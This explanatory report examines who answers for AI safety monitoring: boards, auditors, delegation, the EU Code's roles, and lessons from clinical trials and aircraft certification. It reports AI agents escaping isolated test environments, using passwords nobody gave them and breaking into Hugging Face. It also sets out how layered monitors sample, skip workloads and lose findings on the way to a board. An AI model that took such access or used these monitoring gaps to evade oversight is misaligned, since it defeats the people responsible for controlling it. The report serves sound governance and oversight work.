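# Accountability of AI safety boards and third-party auditors when others do the monitoring

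## Who oversees AI safety and who does the monitoring

Companies that build the most advanced AI models have safety boards that review their main safety decisions, such as whether a new model is ready for release. Some of these boards are committees of the company's board of directors, and others are groups of managers and staff. The companies also increasingly admit third-party auditors, which are outside organisations that verify a developer's claims or practices and report a conclusion other people may rely on. Employees, contractors and software, rather than the boards or auditors, monitor the models from hour to hour and send their findings upward as alerts, reports and summaries.

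Suppose that during an internal test, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) tries a password nobody gave it. An automated monitor flags the attempt, but an analyst takes it for a quirk of the test and closes the case. The safety team includes the case in its quarterly summary as one of several thousand closed alerts. A committee of the board reads the summary. Some months later, an outside auditor reads the committee's records and finds them in order.

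If the password attempt was the start of a break-in, who is accountable for the dismissed flag? The analyst made the mistake, but a manager set the number of flags an analyst must clear in a shift, the committee accepted a summary that could not have revealed the error, and the auditor drew a conclusion from documents several steps removed from the event.

Real chains have more software in them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its own in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* sets out the steps:

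- Lightweight classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity.
- A second AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- If that reviewer flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside records before it alerts a human responder.

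Software can therefore drop a case at several points before any person sees it. To check the probes, OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity they clear and passes it to the next layer. The other 95% goes no further. Activity from its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward, and from internal use of its coding agent, Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer. In a system like this, there may be no analyst to blame, only the people who designed the monitor, set its thresholds and accepted its error rate.

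### Having a task and answering for it

*Monitoring* is the routine, continuing observation of models, agents and safeguards by people or software. *Oversight* means reviewing the results of monitoring, deciding what to do about them, and making sure the monitoring works.

That last duty is easy to neglect, and it was central to OpenAI's worst known incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations, according to the Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. Those monitors therefore produced no flags that an analyst could have wrongly dismissed. The gap was in the choice of which workloads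 to cover, which is a matter for whoever oversees the monitoring.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its strengthened monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it already understood and, as Diario TI points out, nobody has published an independent validation.

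*Delegation* is giving another person, team, firm or system a task while keeping some or all of the responsibility for how it is done. In the password example, the committee delegates monitoring to the safety team, which delegates most of it to software. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The difference is clearest with software. A company can delegate spotting escapes to a classifier, but a classifier cannot justify itself to a board or lose its job, so some person has to answer for what it misses. Accountability is harder to settle for analysts. It seems fair to hold them accountable for the care they took over one flag, but much less fair to hold them accountable for a workload they did not choose. A written division of duties can settle some of this in advance.

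*Liability* is narrower and means legal exposure to damages, penalties or court orders. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A manager can be accountable to the chief executive for a missed alert without any legal exposure, and a company can be liable for a failure that no employee has to explain.

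*Assurance* is a stated degree of confidence in a claim, given by someone other than the person making it. For example, OpenAI's security team might claim that its monitors catch most escapes. An outside assessor would provide assurance by testing the monitors and signing its own conclusion about that claim.

### The three lines model

Banks and other heavily regulated businesses have for years divided these roles using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains. The first line is the operating teams, who build and run the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which set standards, advise the operating teams and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the first two and reports to the board independently of management. Outside auditors and regulators are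 separate from all three lines.

Under this model, the people who want to ship a product are not the only judges of its safety, and the board gets information that does not pass through management.

AI monitoring fits the three lines model a little awkwardly. OpenAI's high-priority alerts go to members of its security and training teams, so some responders may belong to the group whose training run is in question. This is sensible for containment, since those people know how to stop the run. It would be a poor way to decide whether the monitoring is good enough, which is a job for the second or third line.

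AI companies have made few public commitments to the third line. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored 0% on involving internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scored 75% on that criterion, and only three others (G42, Cohere and Microsoft) mentioned anything similar. The median score for risk governance as a whole was 20%, although a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%.

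These scores measure what companies wrote down in 2025. A large listed company may well have an internal audit department that its AI policy never mentions, but outsiders cannot hold a company to a role that appears in no public document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) provides for legal and compliance reviews and for outside audits of information security, but gives internal audit no role in checking safety work.

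### What each company's bodies can decide

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through internal and external oversight, among the features these policies share. The policies differ a good deal in who makes the final decisions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, reads separate reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then judges the remaining risk. As OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the company's leadership approves or rejects these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

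The committee's one strong power is that it can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, which OpenAI (2025) confirmed in an update on its voluntary commitments. Releases don't require the committee's approval, so leadership's decision stands unless the committee intervenes. The power is therefore useful only if the committee learns of a reason to use it, and it learns a great deal from the people it oversees. When OpenAI set up the committee in its current role in September 2024, senior management was to brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, according to The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns*.

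The 2026 framework adds a second board. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the European Union, and its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI presents material changes to the framework "for oversight" to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The framework does not require either body to vote on them. More may change soon, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

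Anthropic relies more on one named person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, this officer approved training and deployment decisions together with the chief executive, received reports of non-compliance and had to tell the board about serious cases. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust has influence because it can elect a majority of the directors, but it does not approve individual releases.

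The other large developers have been less specific about who makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 sent plans for models that reached a warning threshold to "appropriate" governance bodies and gave three councils as examples, so it is unclear which of them decides. Microsoft's policy of the same month gave the final decision on deployment to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta's policy left it to senior leaders. Stelling and colleagues found that across the industry it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

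### Outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work as embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside the company for a period, with agreed access to its systems, records and staff. ITPro describes their assignments.

| Assessor | Background | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit that measures what AI agents can do | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
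| Apollo Research | Specialist in deceptive behaviour by AI models | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it |
| Transluce | Non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training |
| Goodfire | Company that studies the internal workings of models | Analysis of models during training, for debugging and alignment |

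METR's assessment of monitoring comes closest to an audit of the people and software that do it. Goodfire is closer to a consultant. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish them, and outsiders should probably treat them as useful research more than as assurance. Some researchers think none of the four has broad enough access, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

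Governments have their own assessors, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024, OpenAI agreed to let the US government research, test and evaluate its models. Commercial firms do more traditional audits. OpenAI's security controls undergo SOC 2 audits, a standard American examination of how a company protects data, and are certified under ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. Such an audit can help establish who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but it provides little evidence about whether an agent will try a stolen password.

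### Who does the watching, and why boards hand it over

Automated monitors do most of the routine work, supported by safety and security staff. The Advisory Group has relied on other people's monitoring from the start. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI assigned monitoring to a Preparedness team, which was to summarize its work in regular reports for the group. OpenAI also screens and trains contractors along with employees, but its framework does not specify what monitoring the contractors do. OpenAI lists user complaints and notices from regulators or the press as other ways it may learn of an incident.

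Customers do some of the monitoring. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers for its most capable models in outside use. Where the product allows it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can route alerts to their own security teams. A customer who receives such an alert is in effect acting as the analyst, even if they ignore it.

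A board could not do this monitoring itself because there is too much to review. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's monitors cover every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, along with all internal Codex traffic. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

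Speed also matters. In September 2026, a model in training found a way onto the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. A committee that works from scheduled briefings could not have responded that quickly.

The work also requires expertise that few directors have. Judging an alert can mean interpreting a model's internal activity or matching a transcript against network logs. When the Safety and Security Committee took its current form, The Decoder listed its members as a professor who headed a machine learning department, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. These members were a reasonable group for weighing whether to release a model, but at least two of the four had demanding jobs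 elsewhere and could not have spent their days reading alerts.

Even if directors had unlimited time and the right training, they would still have a good reason to stay out of routine monitoring. A board that cleared the flags itself would then be reviewing its own work, and the company would need someone else to oversee it. Keeping the roles separate avoids this but leaves the board dependent on what the monitors and their managers choose to pass on.

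## How duties are divided when monitoring is handed to others

A board that leaves monitoring to staff and software still has duties of its own. The FCA, which regulates financial firms in the UK, suggests that they consider setting up a risk committee, but it holds the whole governing body "ultimately responsible for risk governance throughout the business". This settles who answers in the end, but not what they have to do in the meantime. Anyone who hands monitoring to someone else keeps at least five duties:

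- to choose a delegate who can do the work
- to define the task, including what the delegate must report and when
- to provide enough people, computing power and access
- to check that the work is sound
- to act on what the delegate finds

Competence is harder to judge in software than in people. A monitor that works well on chat transcripts may work poorly on an agent's commands in a code repository, so the delegator needs to know how often it misses the kind of activity it will be monitoring. Someone also has to choose the monitor again whenever the monitored model changes, because a monitor that could follow the old model may not be able to follow the new one.

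The task has to be specific enough for a board to tell whether the delegate has failed at it. "Watch the agents for misbehaviour" is too vague. Constantin reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and a board can ask how often the monitors met that target. Even a well-defined task needs enough funding. If a manager halves the number of analysts, each flag gets half the attention, and the monitoring is weaker even though the policy is the same.

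A board can pay someone else to check the work, and usually should, but it then has to check that party's work too. At some point, someone responsible for the result has to look at some of the evidence directly.

Acting on findings can be the most disruptive duty. After a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. No analyst could have made that decision, so a finding like this has to reach someone with the authority to order such a pause.

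### When nobody owns the result

Suppose a policy requires the research team to register its agent workloads, the safety team to monitor registered workloads, and the security team to answer alerts. A researcher starts a new kind of evaluation that doesn't fit any category on the registration form. The evaluation isn't registered, so the safety team doesn't monitor it and the security team gets no alert. An agent escapes, and all three teams can show that they did their jobs.

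The policy does not name a person responsible for catching escapes from any workload. Someone with that responsibility would have a reason to ask what the form leaves out.

OpenAI had a similar gap before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The explanation is believable, but it leaves open who was supposed to make that estimate and who should have revisited it as the model improved.

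Public policies often leave unclear who is responsible for a task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes response teams that investigate the cause, scope and impact of an incident. The company then works towards longer-term solutions and may hold a retrospective "if needed". The passage does not specify who must confirm that the solution worked. OpenAI also has an internal incident response plan, which may well name such a person.

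Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development. They accept that this discretion may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain. But it also means outsiders can't easily tell after a failure whether anyone broke a commitment.

Reorganisations can also separate a duty from its owner. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its original monitoring team, the Preparedness team, in July, but OpenAI maintained that the team still existed. Whichever account is right, a company can avoid the problem by attaching the duty to a senior post and requiring a handover whenever the post changes.

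### The four roles in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In Commitment 8, companies agree to define who manages systemic risks, meaning the large-scale harms these models could cause.

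The chapter divides the work into four roles and describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough:

| Role | Work | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, with operational managers below them |
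| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring the risk processes, including through risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not responsible for research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the overseeing body whether the risk processes are adequate | Someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by internal audit and, as appropriate, outside assessors |

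The executive in the third role monitors the company's risk processes, which is an unusual sense of "monitoring". Operational teams under the owners would normally watch the models from hour to hour.

The argument for giving the head of research ownership of the risk is that this person can change the project. A risk officer with no control over training runs would be accountable for other people's decisions. But the head of research also has strong reasons to keep a project moving. To address this conflict of interest, the Code requires a different executive for support and monitoring.

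The Code is also fairly strong on resources. The board must oversee whether people with assigned responsibilities have enough staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Including information is sensible because a risk officer who can't see the monitoring logs can't do very much, even with a large team.

Under the Code, companies should also promote a healthy risk culture. Suggested signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. These are examples rather than requirements, but they're useful because a board can check them without understanding the technology.

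Commitment 8 leaves each company to decide who can stop a release or shut down an agent, and it involves internal and external assurance providers only "if available". Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that the Code places no direct obligations on an outside assurance provider. A company that hires a weak auditor must itself explain to the EU's AI Office why its assurance was adequate.

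### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 was still in force on 1 September 2026, when the company used it in *Path to Astra* to place Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the framework's appendix on decision-making, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject the group's advice, and decides whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

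The committee began by making recommendations and later gained authority as an independent oversight committee of the board, as OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation.

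The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the reorganisation because they supervise charities in their states. California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection. Under the terms that Jennings set out:

- The Foundation's committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models across OpenAI.
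- It can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's board, whose meetings the chair can attend as an observer.
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

The power to halt a release even if it meets the thresholds stops leadership from treating compliance with its own framework as enough to justify it. The chair's right to observe meetings also gives the committee some information that management hasn't selected.

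These terms fit releases better than internal use. A power to halt releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal evaluation. The committee would have had to use its broader power to require mitigation measures, which seems to cover evaluations.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's newer process. A model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before external release. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves unclear which decisions the group has to see.

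Anthropic's safety officer takes part in the decision itself. The table uses the 2025 text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write reports on capabilities and safeguards, with feedback from other teams and outside experts |
| Who decides | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together |
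| Who is informed | The Safety and Security Committee, which can ask for more | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the company deploys a model that has needed a full capability report |
| Who may reverse the decision | The board; the committee can also require mitigation or halt a release | The board, through its ordinary authority over the chief executive |

Anthropic's officer can withhold approval, whereas OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisory group. But an officer who has approved a decision is then badly placed to review it, which weakens Anthropic's apparent advantage. OpenAI's arrangement keeps the advice separate from the decision, and the committee would have a clear reason to look closer if it heard that leadership had overruled a recommendation. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stronger on timing because the board and the Trust received the evidence while they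 could still object.

Outsiders often can't tell which body made a decision. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not identify who decided. Leadership may have followed the group's advice, or the committee may have stepped in, and the two would be quite different evidence of how well the system works.

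### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four clauses, in which each company agrees to:

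- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways
- empower an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that any issues are fixed
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether they work as intended
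- designate an independent committee of the board to oversee this work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that any issues are fixed

These layers resemble the four roles in the EU Code, but the accord has much less detail on who can fill them. The internal team does not have to be separate from research and product development. The companies have also not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although they plan to meet regularly to set standards.

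The accord has two useful features. Auditors and the teams operating the controls both report to the board committee, so senior management isn't the committee's only source of information. The accord also makes somebody responsible for fixing problems, which many company policies don't.

The accord makes both the internal team and the board committee responsible for making sure that issues are fixed. A sensible reading is that the team gets the repairs done and the committee confirms them. But if a fault stays open for six months, each could claim to have been relying on the other. The accord also gives the committee no stated power to stop a model, so a company could comply with the accord while giving its committee fewer powers than OpenAI's already had.

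OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to the accord, according to ITPro. This is some evidence that a voluntary promise can change what a company does, although OpenAI faced several pressures at the time, including California's lawsuit.

### Clinical trials

Drug companies have delegated monitoring for decades. The sponsor of a clinical trial (usually the company developing the drug) often hires a contract research organisation to run some or all of it. The contractor's monitors visit hospitals, check that doctors are following the trial plan, and compare the reported data with patients' records, which the sponsor may never see.

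The main international standard is *ICH E6(R3)*, a guideline on good clinical practice that regulators and drug industry bodies completed in January 2025. Under this guideline, a sponsor may transfer its activities to a contractor but remains ultimately responsible for them, including for the safety of participants and the reliability of the data. The sponsor must assess whether the contractor is suitable, document what it has transferred, and oversee the important work, including anything the contractor subcontracts.

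Under 21 CFR 312.52, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, a sponsor can transfer responsibility for any or all of its obligations to a contract research organisation, but must do so in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some obligations, the document must describe each one, and any obligation it leaves out stays with the sponsor. A contractor that fails to meet an obligation it has taken on faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would.

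If a contractor agrees to monitor 40 hospitals but skips half of the visits, the FDA can act against the contractor directly under its regulation. Under the international guideline, the sponsor must also show how it chose and supervised the contractor. The two rules can operate together, and in its 2013 guidance on trial monitoring, the FDA advised sponsors that they remain responsible for overseeing any monitoring they transfer.

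The rule about unlisted obligations would be valuable in AI. It removes the gap in the registration example, because whoever delegated the monitoring would still be responsible for a workload that nobody listed. It also gives the delegator a reason to write a careful list.

The transfer rule is harder to copy because it works only when the contractor is a legal person that the FDA can inspect and penalise. An automated monitor isn't a legal person, so it can't take on the duties. An AI company could transfer them to an outside monitoring firm, but unless a regulator could act against that firm, the transfer would mostly be a contract between two companies. For automated monitors, the international guideline is the better model because the company keeps full responsibility under it.

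### Aircraft certification

In aviation, the regulator delegates to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, it authorises a manufacturer to set up a unit of employees who examine designs and make official findings on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, and the FAA supervises the unit and can choose to make particular findings itself.

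Boeing had such a unit when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false data from a single sensor.

Several official reviews examined how the FAA had approved the system:

- A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had too little awareness of MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA.
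- The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of the test, but the agency was not told.
- The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

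The inspector general's office also traced a communication failure within the FAA. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during flight testing in 2016, and FAA flight-test staff knew about the change. But key certification engineers, who needed this information for their decisions, told investigators that they had not known about it.

The House committee also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding representatives perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing therefore had evidence of a problem two years before the first crash, although the survey can't show how many findings the pressure changed.

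A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical of delegation than some other reviews. It concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an appropriate part of it, though it recommended improvements. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the FAA would need far more engineers to do without delegation, and most of the failures above concern what the agency knew and how well it protected the people acting for it.

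A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people large manufacturers choose for these units and to assign its own advisers to them. The law also prohibits manufacturers from interfering with their work. For new safety-critical features, the FAA must validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates certain findings. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganised unit offered fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and how they ranked staff for furloughs.

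The FAA can also take back work it has delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it returned part of that authority, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA regularly examine finished aircraft and maintain its ability to do the work itself.

Safety staff who judge their employer's AI models for a board committee are in a similar position to Boeing's representatives. The company sets their pay, and their findings can delay its most valuable product. A committee that wants honest findings should probably have a say in their appointment, pay and dismissal. It also needs its own technical advisers. The FAA could legally overrule Boeing's unit but did not understand MCAS well enough to know that it should.

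### A worked example

A coding agent that OpenAI's own staff use for everyday work shows how these duties can end up with no one. Staff can give such models access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome. Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that external assurance largely excluded risks from companies' internal use of advanced models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

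OpenAI does have a strong system for stopping research jobs, described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A service called Control Room gives each job an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the system running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

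Every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described fully rigorous safety cases as an aspiration, and the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

The table shows who has each duty for the coding agent. A gap means the public documents and reports discussed here don't settle the matter, although OpenAI may have settled it internally.

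| Duty | Who has it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent for staff use | A safety review, which the Safety Advisory Group may examine | **Gap:** no named approver |
| Decide what the monitors cover | OpenAI's rule covers all internal deployments that use tools | **Gap:** nobody named to look for uses that slip past the rule |
| Watch the agent | Automated monitors | None |
| Answer alerts | Human responders | None |
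| Stop the agent | Control Room, for research jobs | **Gap:** unclear whether it covers everyday staff use |
| Fund the monitoring | Company leadership | **Gap:** no published minimum for staff or computing power |
| Test the monitors | OpenAI's own teams; METR, for the largest training run | **Gap:** no announced outside test of monitoring for staff use |
| Fix faults | Response teams investigate | **Gap:** nobody named to confirm the fix |
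| Answer for the overall result | Company leadership | **Gap:** no single named executive |

Suppose an AI agent repairing code finds a colleague's password in a log file and uses it to open a restricted database. A monitor flags the session, and a responder ends it within minutes. Monitoring and response, the two duties with no gap, have worked well.

The next morning, someone has to find out why the log contained a password and whether the agent did the same thing in sessions the monitors missed. Someone also has to decide whether staff should keep using the agent in the meantime. The responder can raise these harder questions but may not have the authority to settle any of them.

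OpenAI could close several of the gaps by making one executive, outside research and product development, answerable to the Safety and Security Committee for catching unauthorised actions by the company's internal agents. This executive would keep any duty not assigned to someone else, just as the sponsor of a drug trial keeps any obligation it has not listed as transferred. The executive would also need authority to suspend an agent without first asking the teams that depend on it.

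## What reaches a safety board in reports and what is lost on the way

A responder who stops an AI agent learns something about how it behaves, but the board committee responsible for safety may never hear what the responder learned. Several people between them each decide whether to pass a finding on. They have to leave out most findings, but the committee sees only what they keep, so it can't easily tell whether they left out the right ones.

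### From raw log to board paper

Suppose an AI agent isn't allowed to use the internet during a test, but it reaches an outside website through a service it shares with other agents. The log records the connection among millions of routine events. A director will read about the connection only if it is passed on through five stages, and somebody at each stage has a reason to leave it out.

| Stage | Who filters | What drops out | Reason to drop it |
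|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whoever sets the monitors' coverage and thresholds | Activity with no monitor, or with a score below the threshold | Every extra alert costs computing power and staff time |
| Triage | Analyst or on-call engineer | Alerts with a familiar or innocent explanation | Closing an alert is quick, while stopping a colleague's experiment over a false alarm is embarrassing |
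| Summary | Safety or security manager | Individual cases and doubts, which become totals and trends | The summary is also a report on the manager's own team |
| Escalation | Senior executives | Problems they believe they have fixed | Bad news may delay a release they have promised |
| Agenda | Committee chair, and the executives who prepare the papers | Whatever doesn't fit into the meeting | Release decisions have deadlines and old alerts don't |

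In this example, an agent crosses a boundary and the monitor raises an alert. An analyst finds that the agent was trying to open a file its task required. This explanation is true and makes the event look harmless, so the analyst closes the alert as a configuration fault. The monthly summary counts 40 configuration faults, down from 55 the month before, and the manager presents the drop as an improvement. The committee won't learn that an agent crossed a boundary, even though nobody has lied.

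The finding was lost when the analyst chose a category, well before anyone had to shorten the report. A one-page summary could still have included it if the alert form had included a field for whether the agent left its permitted environment, whatever the reason. A committee may improve the papers it receives more by changing the form than by asking for longer papers.

Another option is to shorten the chain by moving risk analysts into the engineering teams, beside the people who can fix the fault. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Moving the analysts probably speeds up repairs, but their reports may then go through the managers whose systems they criticise, which is worse for the board.

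### How much gets through

Suppose the monitors detect 90% of serious findings, analysts pass on 80% of those, and managers put 70% of what they receive into the committee's papers. The chance that the committee sees any one serious finding is then:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

Out of 1,000 serious findings, 900 get past detection, 720 get past triage and 504 reach the committee. Each stage passes on at least 70% of the serious findings it receives, but the committee still misses about half of the total. In a longer chain of five stages, each would have to pass on about 98% for the committee to see 90%.

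These numbers are made up, but they show why better detection can help less than expected. A perfect monitor would raise the total only from 50% to 56%, because the people further up would still lose 44% of what it found. Raising the managers' rate from 70% to 80% would raise the total slightly more, to 58%, and might need only a clearer rule about what to include.

The multiplication works for a typical finding, but some findings are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half are obvious and pass every stage, while the other half are subtle and pass the three stages with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The average at each stage is the same as before, and the committee now sees about 60% of all findings but only 19% of the subtle ones. New kinds of misbehaviour are likely to be subtle, since nobody has a category for them yet.

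A committee can also calculate how much a report with no bad news should reassure it. If it believes there is a 20% chance of a serious finding in any quarter, and that it would hear about such a finding half the time, then a report without one should lower its estimate for that quarter only to about 11%.

### Scheduled reports, urgent reports and materiality

A *periodic report* arrives on a fixed date whether or not anything has happened. It is useful for spotting trends, such as a slow rise in the number of alerts per agent, and a missing one is easy to notice. An *event-triggered report* is sent as soon as something meets a stated condition. It is much faster, but if nobody recognises the event, no report is sent and nobody notices that it's missing.

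Periodic reports are too slow for many AI incidents. If a committee meets every 91 days and a problem takes 46 days to develop from a first sign into serious harm, there is only about an even chance that a meeting falls in between. Even then, the committee will see the sign in its reports only if it appears before the deadline for the meeting's papers.

Urgent reports depend on a *materiality threshold*, which separates what must be reported to the board from what need not be. In accounting, an error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of someone using the accounts. Many accountants start with a rule of thumb, such as 5% of profit. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 1999 that companies should not rely on such a rule alone, because a small error can be material if it hides an unlawful payment or turns a loss into a profit. Companies also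 have to consider whether small errors are material when taken together.

Both warnings apply to AI. The amount of harm is a poor test of whether to report a finding to the committee, because a harmless escape can reveal the same weakness as a harmful one. A better test is whether the finding could change a decision the committee is entitled to make, such as halting a release. Several minor findings could meet that test together even if none does alone, so somebody has to review them together.

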